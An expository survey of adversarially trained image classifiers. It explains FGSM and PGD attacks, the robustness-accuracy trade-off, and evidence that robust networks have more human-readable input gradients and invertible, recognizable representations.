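# Human-like gradients and features in adversarially trained image models

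## Adversarial examples and training against norm-bounded perturbations

Adversarial training is a method of training image classifiers so that small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels do not change their predictions. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and gives a score to each of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "airliner". Researchers developed adversarial training as a defence because they had found that an attacker could make a classifier choose the wrong class without visibly altering the picture. Adversarially trained networks also differ from ordinary ones in ways that the training objective does not specify. People can recognize objects in their gradients and reconstruct images from their internal activations, and the networks often perform better when reused for a new task.

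Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make AlexNet assign each one to a class they had chosen. In one set of examples, the altered photographs look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly sixteen times weaker brought accuracy to zero.

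### How a gradient produces an adversarial example

A network's loss, usually written L(θ, x, y), depends on its parameters θ, the image x and the label y. It is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Ordinary training uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, then adjusts them slightly to lower the loss. Backpropagation also gives the derivative with respect to each pixel, so an attacker can hold the parameters fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. *Machine Learning*, Mądry's lecture on robustness, presents the two procedures side by side and illustrates the second with a photograph that a network classifies as a pig with 91% confidence. Adding a faint pattern makes the network classify it as an airliner with 99% confidence.

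The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The method uses only the sign of each derivative, so it moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε. A single step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store, changed the label that the GoogLeNet network gave to a photograph.

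Simple arithmetic helps explain why such small perturbations can change a classifier's output. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of values even though none moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of average magnitude 0.01 and a step of 1/255, the score moves by about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds for a class, those odds change by a factor of more than 300. Steps of the same size in random directions would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because their effects would mostly cancel.

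Goodfellow and his co-authors thought this was also the main cause of the weakness in deep networks, but that claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not lie in the same linear region, meaning a set of inputs over which the network acts as one weighted sum. It also found that the network's behaviour is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The arithmetic, which is exact for linear models, is therefore only a guide for deep ones.

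### Measuring the size of a change

Research on adversarial examples mostly measures the size of a change δ with two Lp norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget ε is the largest size allowed, and the set of all changes within it is called a norm ball.

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The L∞ budget is 0.10 and the L2 budget is 0.15.

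| Change | New values | L∞ size | L2 size | Permitted under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 on every pixel | 0.25, 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | both |
| +0.10 on every pixel | 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | L∞ only |
| +0.15 on the first pixel | 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 | L2 only |
| +0.15 on the first two | 0.35, 0.65, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.21 | neither |

An L∞ bound limits how much each pixel value can change, but every value can change by that much at once. An L2 bound limits the overall size of the perturbation, which can be spread faintly across the image or concentrated in one spot. For a 224-by-224 colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 bound of 3 allows a shift of about two brightness levels out of 255 in every value, or a change from black to white in three pixels.

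Researchers would like to use the set of all changes that people do not notice, but nobody has a formula for that set, so they use the norm ball as a stand-in. Szegedy and colleagues relied on the observation that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues added that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences too fine for the image format to record. The ball is also easy to compute with. If the loss is treated as linear, the best single step inside the ball has a simple formula. A change that has grown too large is also easy to bring back inside.

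The researchers who built on this choice treated it as provisional. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted a set that captures perceptual similarity, settled on the L∞ ball, and left richer notions of similarity to future research. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, pointed to rotations and shifts, which can be large in any Lp norm without obscuring the content, and called the "right" set of perturbations a domain-specific question. Mądry told his audience that the choice was important but set it aside because a model has to cope with small norm-bounded changes in any case. There is a separate dispute about whether a real attacker would stay inside the ball.

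### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss small on average over images and labels drawn from the data:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted change could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

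The inner maximization carries out the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies FGSM in several small steps. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. One training step runs as follows.

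1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, and hold the parameters fixed.
2. Move each image to a random starting point inside its norm ball. A pixel value of 100 may start anywhere from 92 to 108; say it starts at 105.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every value by 2 in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the sign is positive, 105 becomes 107.
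5. Project, which means returning any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest edge. A second positive step would take 107 to 109, and projection sets it to 108.
6. Repeat the third, fourth and fifth operations until the seven steps are done.
7. Update the parameters by ordinary gradient descent on the altered images, with their original labels.

Each update therefore takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Under an L2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this variant for the one-step attack. Projection then shrinks the whole change back to length ε.

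Seven crude steps might not find anything close to the worst case. Mądry's group started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate maxima, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will not find something much worse, though it cannot rule out a rare, isolated exception. A theorem justifies the update in the last step for smooth functions. Common networks are not smooth, but the worst-case loss fell steadily when they were trained this way, which supports using the update for them too.

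Substitutes that take less computation than the search do poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random noise of size ε, it still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, about as many as a network with no such training. Training on FGSM examples cut that error from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, networks trained only on FGSM examples overfit to them and had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD could also fail when the network was small, sometimes producing a network that assigned every image to the same class.

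### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the price

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within the budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, and a better attack can only lower it. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

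Adversarial training reduces standard accuracy more on harder data. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used an L2 budget of 3 to train ResNet-50, a widely used architecture, on two datasets. These were ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of those classes into nine broad ones.

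| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Results have improved since then, but robust models are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with a small L2 budget to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of those comparisons use a similar architecture because no figure exists for the exact one; with exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 93.6% clean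 accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For ImageNet, the figures are 78.80% and 62.12%, with half that budget. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of this loss may be unavoidable, and they prove it for an artificial task. In this task, one feature of the input matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier uses the average. An attacker can shift each weak feature slightly so that the average predicts the wrong label, but these shifts are too small to flip the first feature. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it trains on. Real photographs may not have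 this structure, but the theorem shows how resisting an attack can require a model to give up useful information. They also found that with very few training images, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

### Input gradients and representations

If robust models rely on different information, the gradient that drives the attack is the obvious place to look for it. An input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of the score for one class, with respect to every pixel value. It has the same shape as the image, so one can draw it as a picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this for the class score, using a single backpropagation pass, and called the result a saliency map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the map is brightest where a small change to a pixel would most change the score. Raw maps from ordinary networks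 tend to be noisy.

Drawing a gradient as an image requires a few choices, because derivatives can be negative and have no natural brightness. For colour photographs, Tsipras and colleagues clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. For MNIST, they used red and blue for the two signs. They did no other processing, such as smoothing. The resulting picture shows which pixels matter relative to one another but hides the gradient's overall size. It also describes only the effect of very small changes to the image, so a bright region doesn't prove that the network would fail without it.

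Engstrom and colleagues define the representation R(x) of an image as the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. R(x) is a much shorter list of numbers than the list of pixel values. The final layer only takes weighted sums of these numbers, so R(x) must contain whatever the network uses to tell a dog from a frog, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The L2 distance between two representations measures how similar the images are to the network, which may have little to do with how similar they look to a person.

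Adversarial training changes both a model's input gradients and the features it learns. Tsipras et al. found that the gradients of adversarially trained models follow edges that a person would pick out, while those of standard models look like noise. They listed this among the "unexpected benefits" of robustness. Engstrom et al. went further and treated the min-max objective as a way to choose which features a network learns, with security as only one reason to use it. If adversarial training mainly changes what a model learns, the implications for its use as a defence and for the study of how networks process images remain an open question.

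## Input gradients that people can read

Tsipras and colleagues compared gradients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. On each dataset they trained one network normally and others against PGD, with either an L∞ or an L2 budget. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks (ResNets) for the other two. They also attacked the trained networks, mostly with much larger budgets than in training, to see what the altered images looked like. The table gives the training and attack budgets for pixel values from 0 to 1.

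| Dataset | L∞, training | L∞, altered images | L2, training | L2, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.125 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1 | 40 |

These networks' input gradients follow visible edges after adversarial training but look like noise after ordinary training. Earlier researchers had needed elaborate extra techniques to get recognizable structure from a standard network's gradients, but the robust networks' gradients needed only clipping and rescaling.

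The altered images differ just as clearly between standard and robust networks. Starting from a test image, the researchers ran PGD to find the image with the highest loss inside the larger budget. The result looks like the original with noise on top for a standard network, but often looks like a member of another class for a robust one. The budgets are large enough to allow this, since an L2 change of 40 is equivalent to changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by about 26 brightness levels out of 255. A person may well agree that the class has changed, so these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

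When the researchers blended an original image with its altered version in varying proportions, the intermediate images looked like plausible steps from one class to the other. Their plausibility is notable because blending any two images produces a smooth sequence, but not necessarily a plausible one. Researchers had mostly obtained such sequences from generative models, which are trained to produce images.

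Some defences only seem to work because they leave the attacker with a useless gradient, and a different attack then breaks them. If following a robust network's gradient turns a picture of one class into a picture of another, the gradient still carries information, so a useless gradient is less likely to explain the network's resistance.

All of this evidence is visual. The paper prints gradients for a few images, along with ten randomly chosen ones in an appendix, and readers have to judge the difference themselves. Nobody rated the pictures, and the paper gives no score for how readable they are. Tsipras and colleagues called the experiments "only exploratory" and asked for a deeper investigation.

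### Penalizing the gradient directly

A different training method had already produced a similar effect. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The larger λ is, the less any small change in the image affects the loss. Drucker and Le Cun proposed this method in 1992 and called it "double backpropagation" because each update also has to differentiate the gradient.

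Ross and Doshi-Velez were partly reacting to the way people explained networks. Researchers who found raw gradients too noisy to read averaged them over many nearby images. But attackers use the raw gradient, so smoothing away background noise may hide a real sensitivity to the background. Ross and Doshi-Velez thought the noise might be a fault in the network itself, and tried to remove it through training.

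They tested the idea on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on images of letters (notMNIST). The penalized networks' gradients were smoother and looked easier to interpret, although the researchers said they could make no quantitative claim about this. In a pilot study, eleven people looked at digits that an attack had altered to make a network choose a particular wrong answer. On MNIST, people thought the attacker's target was the best label for 16.4% of the images made against a penalized network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. People also found the penalized networks' mistakes unreasonable less often, but with so few participants the differences were not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

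In the same comparison, the gradients of adversarially trained networks were only slightly more readable than those of ordinary ones. These results may differ from those of Tsipras and colleagues because the two groups trained against different attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez used a mixture of clean images and one-step FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3, and Mądry's group had found that FGSM training with a large budget gives no resistance to PGD. If readable gradients come with robustness, those networks may not have been robust enough to have them.

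### Putting numbers on the effect

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a gradient resembles the image. They defined alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla_x f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2}$$

where f is the score of the predicted class, and the angle brackets mean multiplying image and gradient pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Take an image of two pixels with values 3 and 4. A gradient of (3, 4) gives an alignment of 5, the highest possible for this image. A gradient of (1, 0) gives 3, and (4, −3), which is at right angles to the image, gives 0.

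Alignment is the same as robustness for the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and goes by the sign of the sum. Its gradient is the list of weights. With weights (1, 0), the decision flips where the first pixel reaches 0, so the image (3, 4) is exactly 3 away from the boundary. Moving the boundary further from an image therefore means making the weights look more like the image. Deep networks have constant terms and nonlinearities that break this equality, so whether the relation holds for them is an empirical question.

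Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and a series of ImageNet networks, using the gradient penalty at many strengths. They measured robustness as the smallest change an attack needed, on 1,000 images per network. Median alignment rose with median robustness across the ImageNet networks, and on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, they found no correlation across individual images, so photographs that were harder to attack did not have gradients that looked more like them. On MNIST, this correlation was strong. In the ImageNet network they examined, the product inside the absolute value was also centred near zero, so the gradient resembled the photograph's negative about as often as the photograph. They attribute the difference between the datasets to how far each network departs from a linear one.

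Other researchers have measured sparsity, meaning how few pixels hold most of the gradient. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, linked L∞ adversarial training to sparse maps, with a proof for one-layer networks. They used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. A common measure of sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same gradient magnitude and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it.

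Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, computed the index for standard and adversarially trained networks. For plain gradients, it rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. It rose only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, but the adversarially trained network there had a robust accuracy of only 12.2%, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of robustness. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that adversarial training lowers the average L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute values. This norm would also fall if the whole gradient shrank without becoming sparser.

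In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested what the maps respond to by comparing maps for clean photographs with maps for stylized and heavily saturated versions. These alterations disturb texture but leave shapes recognizable. The maps of adversarially trained networks followed shapes and edges more closely than those of ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks also lost less accuracy when texture was distorted.

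Alignment and sparsity are both poor evidence that a gradient explains a decision. A gradient that copied the photograph would have the highest possible alignment and be easy to recognize, whatever the network had based its decision on. A gradient can also be sparse and mark the wrong pixels.

### Whether a readable gradient explains the decision

People who use a saliency map as an explanation want it to be faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) calls a map faithful if it marks every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Viewers cannot judge this by looking at the map, because they can see where the object is but not which regions the network used. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a well-known check in which researchers replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones. Many methods still produced much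 the same map, so the map cannot have depended on what the network had learned. Plain gradients pass this check, but passing it does not show that a map is faithful.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed how loose the tie between gradient and decision can be. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and only the differences between logits affect the result. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 7 and 6. Anyone can therefore add the same function g to every logit without changing a single prediction, probability or loss value. The gradient of each logit does change:

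$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla_x \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla_x f_i(x) + \nabla_x g(x)$$

Let g, the function added to every logit, be a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that form a picture of a teapot. Every logit gradient then contains a teapot, and if the weights are large enough a viewer will see little else, although the network still classifies every image as it did before.

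Tsipras and colleagues drew the gradient of the loss, which the trick leaves unchanged, so their published pictures are unaffected. Srinivas and Fleuret add, though, that loss gradients can also differ a good deal while the loss values stay close. Ordinary training also doesn't insert unrelated images, such as a teapot, into logit gradients. But if the decisions alone do not determine what a logit gradient looks like, something else must account for its structure in trained networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradient reflects what the network implicitly treats as a typical image of the class. Such a gradient could be easy to recognize without showing why the network made its decision.

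*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests whether large gradient values in trained networks mark the pixels that matter. If they do, an image reduced to those pixels should be easier to classify than one reduced to the pixels with the smallest values. The test procedure, DiffROAR, has four steps.

1. Train a network, standard or robust, and rank the pixels of every image by the magnitude of the gradient.
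2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and blanks the rest, and another copy that keeps only the bottom k%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each copy and measure its test accuracy.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

If the new networks reach 70% accuracy on the top-ranked pixels and 50% on the bottom-ranked ones, the score is 20 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. The method retrains networks because one that has never seen mostly blank images may fail on them for that reason alone.

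The standard networks did surprisingly badly. On CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, standard ResNets had negative scores whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. On Fashion-MNIST, a standard network did no better than a random ranking for most values of k. The score was positive for every k only on SVHN. Robust networks did much better on all four datasets, and a larger training budget raised their scores further. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust networks beat the standard one by roughly 10 to 30 points.

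The paper that introduced DiffROAR acknowledges that the method shows which pixels carry information about the label, but not whether the original network used that information. Blanking pixels can also reveal the label. If a robust network's largest gradients trace the outline of an aeroplane, the remaining pixels form the shape of an aeroplane, and a new network could learn to recognize that shape whatever the pixels contain.

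Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the lines almost never changed a prediction, so the digit alone determined the networks' decisions. The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

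The researchers call the fault in the standard gradients "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative part appears in other images. When they moved the digit to the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved, for a simplified task and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, that a classifier that separates the classes as widely as possible can have gradients of equal size at every position where the signal might appear. They did not explain how adversarial training suppresses the leakage. BlockMNIST is the strongest evidence that robust gradients are more faithful, because the researchers knew what the networks had used. But the task is very simple, and an ordinary photograph offers a network many more features to rely on.

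### Recent tests on robust models

For ordinary images, researchers usually remove pixels in order of their supposed importance and measure how quickly accuracy falls. Bhusal and colleagues used a version called ROAD, which is designed to keep the altered images closer to those the network normally receives. A higher ROAD score means the pixels ranked as important mattered more to the prediction.

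| Dataset | Plain gradient, standard | Plain gradient, robust | Integrated gradients, standard | Integrated gradients, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training made integrated gradients more faithful on two of the three datasets but hardly changed the scores of plain gradients. It did, however, improve people's ratings of plain gradients. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain-gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a five-point scale, without knowing which network each map came from. Their average agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for standard networks and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. Their average agreement that the map led them to trust the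 classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08, even though the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images from both datasets.

In the same experiments, the robust networks' maps changed less than the standard networks' maps when the researchers added noise to the image. But relative to how much each network's outputs changed, the robust maps were less stable on all three datasets, so an explanation could change noticeably while the prediction stayed the same. Adding a blurring step inside the network during adversarial training reduced this relative instability and raised the students' ratings slightly further, to 3.33 for sufficiency and 3.14 for trust.

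Noisy maps can also score well on tests of faithfulness. *Smaller is Better* (2025) compared training methods for road-sign classifiers. The adversarially trained ResNet had noisy maps, as measured by a sparsity score. But when the researchers removed pixels, starting with those the plain gradient ranked highest, this network lost accuracy faster than the others, especially over the first half of the pixels. A faster loss is usually taken to mean that the maps are more faithful.

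Removal tests are unreliable. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* points out that their results depend on how many pixels the researcher removes at a time, what replaces them, and whether the score follows the predicted class or the true one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* found that four common tests rank the same saliency methods in different orders, and it describes a deliberately absurd map, Fake-CAM, that outscored leading methods. The tests are also hard to use for comparing two networks, since one may lose accuracy faster because it handles any missing pixels badly. A steeper fall after adversarial training therefore need not mean that the network's gradient identified the important pixels.

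## Recovering recognizable images from a model's representation

In a standard network, two images that look nothing alike can have nearly the same representation (the activations of the network's penultimate layer). The representation therefore doesn't reliably record what an image shows. Engstrom and colleagues showed this by altering one of two unrelated photographs until its representation nearly matched the other's. The altered photograph still looked almost exactly as it had before.

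Finding such a pair takes only gradient descent on the pixels. The search looks for a change δ to a source image x₁ that brings its representation as close as possible to that of a target image x₂:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

Researchers call this representation inversion, because it goes from a representation back to an image. On a ResNet-50, the procedure runs as follows.

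1. Pass the target through the network and store its representation, a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. Choose a source image, which can be another photograph or random noise.
3. Compute the source's representation and its L2 distance from the stored one.
4. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels.
5. Move the image by a step of size 1 in the direction that reduces the distance.
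6. Repeat the last three operations until the search has taken 10,000 steps.

The search had an L2 limit of 1,000. Two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most 388 apart, so the limit did not restrict the search.

The search is not guaranteed to return the original photograph. The representation has far fewer values than the image, so almost any representation must correspond to a great many images. The important question is which of these images the search finds.

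### Inverting a robust network

For a robust ResNet-50, the search reached images that had the target's main visible features but were not exact copies, whether it began from another photograph or from Gaussian noise. For a standard ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the starting image. Engstrom's group did most of this work on Restricted ImageNet and found nearly identical results on the full ImageNet.

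Inversion also worked for photographs from ImageNet classes that Restricted ImageNet leaves out, and for structured random patterns. The robust network evidently kept much of the information that distinguishes other objects, although it only had to sort images into nine broad groups and could have discarded most of it.

The researchers then limited how far the search could move from the source image. With the standard network, a small change to the image was enough to bring its representation close to the target's. With the robust network, the limit had to be far above the L2 budget of 3 used in training. Even under a tight limit, some of the target's features appeared in the image. Engstrom and colleagues took this as a sign that images may have to look alike to have similar representations in a robust network. The distance alone is not strong evidence for this, because a representation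 that changed slowly in every direction would also require a large change to the image, whatever the final image looked like.

Inversion also makes it possible to blend two images through their representations. For a mixing proportion λ between 0 and 1, the search finds

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \big\|\lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda)R(x_2) - R(x)\big\|_2$$

Averaging the pixels of a dog and a bird gives a double exposure, with each animal showing faintly through the other. The images found through a robust representation looked like plausible intermediate forms, without the double exposure. Those found through a standard network's representation looked much like the pixel averages from which the search began. The robust classifier could blend any two photographs. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images, also give smooth transitions, but only between images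 that the GAN can generate.

### Single features, and robustness as a prior

Researchers call each number in a representation a feature. To see what a feature responds to, they search for an image that makes its value as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

where i is the position of the feature in the list and x₀ is the starting image. For a robust network, 200 steps produced recognizable patterns, and the same feature gave the same kind of pattern from different photographs and from noise. The test photographs with the highest values for that feature contained the pattern too, so the search had not invented it. For a standard network, the result often resembled the starting image or showed abstract shapes that were hard to name. Stopping the search early on a robust network added a feature, such as stripes, to an otherwise intact photograph, a method that researchers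 developed further into image editing.

Earlier work had produced attractive feature visualizations from standard networks, but it relied on regularizers. These are extra terms or operations that favour natural-looking images, for example by smoothing the image or by randomly shifting and rotating it during the search. Regularizers make it difficult to know how much of the image comes from the network. Even with them, features in the penultimate layers of the standard networks GoogLeNet and VGG16 seldom corresponded to anything recognizable.

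Engstrom and colleagues concluded that robustness acts as a prior on features, an assumption the designer builds in before training. They compared it to convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Adversarial training builds in the assumption that small pixel changes do not matter. People ignore those changes, so training a network to ignore them too should favor features more like the ones people use.

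This argument covers only the neighbourhood of each training image, but the effects extend well beyond it. Two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 are about 116 apart in L2 distance, nearly forty times the training budget. The researchers observed that even a small budget changes the representation globally, including for images unlike any in the training set, but they did not derive this from the training objective.

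### How the choice of search changes the verdict

The images in this work persuaded readers by eye, and other groups had reached conflicting conclusions by similar means. Research on "model metamers", images that a network represents identically but people may not recognize, found little in common between people and the later layers of standard networks. Researchers who added regularizers had recovered recognizable images from those same layers. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, traced the disagreement to the loss that each group minimized:

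$$\frac{\|R(x_t)-R(x)\|_2}{\|R(x_t)\|_2} + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x)$$

Here x_t is the target, and the second term is the regularizer, with weight λ. Engstrom's group searched without the regularizer. A "human-leaning" regularizer favours smooth, natural-looking images. Nanda's group added an "adversarial" one, which favours images that look as different from the target as possible while still matching its representation.

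The researchers also ran a survey instead of judging the reconstructions by eye themselves. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose whether a reconstruction looked more like the target or the random noise the search had started from. Each survey used 100 images and three workers, and covered only the search without a regularizer. To compare the three kinds of search, the researchers used LPIPS, which measures visual similarity automatically by comparing images through the early layers of a trained network. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions closer to the target than to the noise. The adversarially trained networks had L2 budgets of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

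| Network and training | People, no regularizer | LPIPS, no regularizer | LPIPS, human-leaning | LPIPS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, robust | 96.0 | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, robust | 38.8 | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 5.3 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, robust | 99.5 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
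| ImageNet, VGG16, robust | 95.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 11.0 |

The survey strongly supports the original finding. People almost always matched the robust ResNet-50's reconstructions to the target and almost never matched the standard ResNet-50's. In a harder task, they matched each reconstruction to one of three similar-looking photographs. They were right 97% of the time for the robust ResNet-50, while guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

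The adversarial search found mismatched images for every network. Even robust networks give nearly the same representation to some pictures that look nothing alike, though an ordinary search tends not to find them. This counts against the suggestion that similar robust representations require similar images. However, LPIPS both guided the adversarial search and scored its results, so the near-zero scores may partly reflect flaws in LPIPS. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks with the search that has no regularizer, because the human-leaning search makes standard networks look better than they should and the adversarial search makes nearly all networks look equally bad.

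LPIPS reliably separates robust networks from standard ones but ranks robust networks poorly against each other. On ImageNet, it placed the robust VGG16 ahead of the robust ResNet-50, the reverse of the human ranking. It also scored robust networks far lower than people did, and its scores varied by tens of points depending on which network it used internally.

The researchers compared training recipes using LPIPS. Adversarial training and its variants TRADES and MART scored far better than standard training. Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping images and altering their colours, helped some adversarially trained networks but not standard ones. The best results on CIFAR-10, at least through the early and middle part of training, came from a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR plus adversarial perturbations. SimCLR is a self-supervised method, which trains a network without labels to give similar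 representations to altered copies of the same image. Networks trained this way typically had lower accuracy than those trained with labels.

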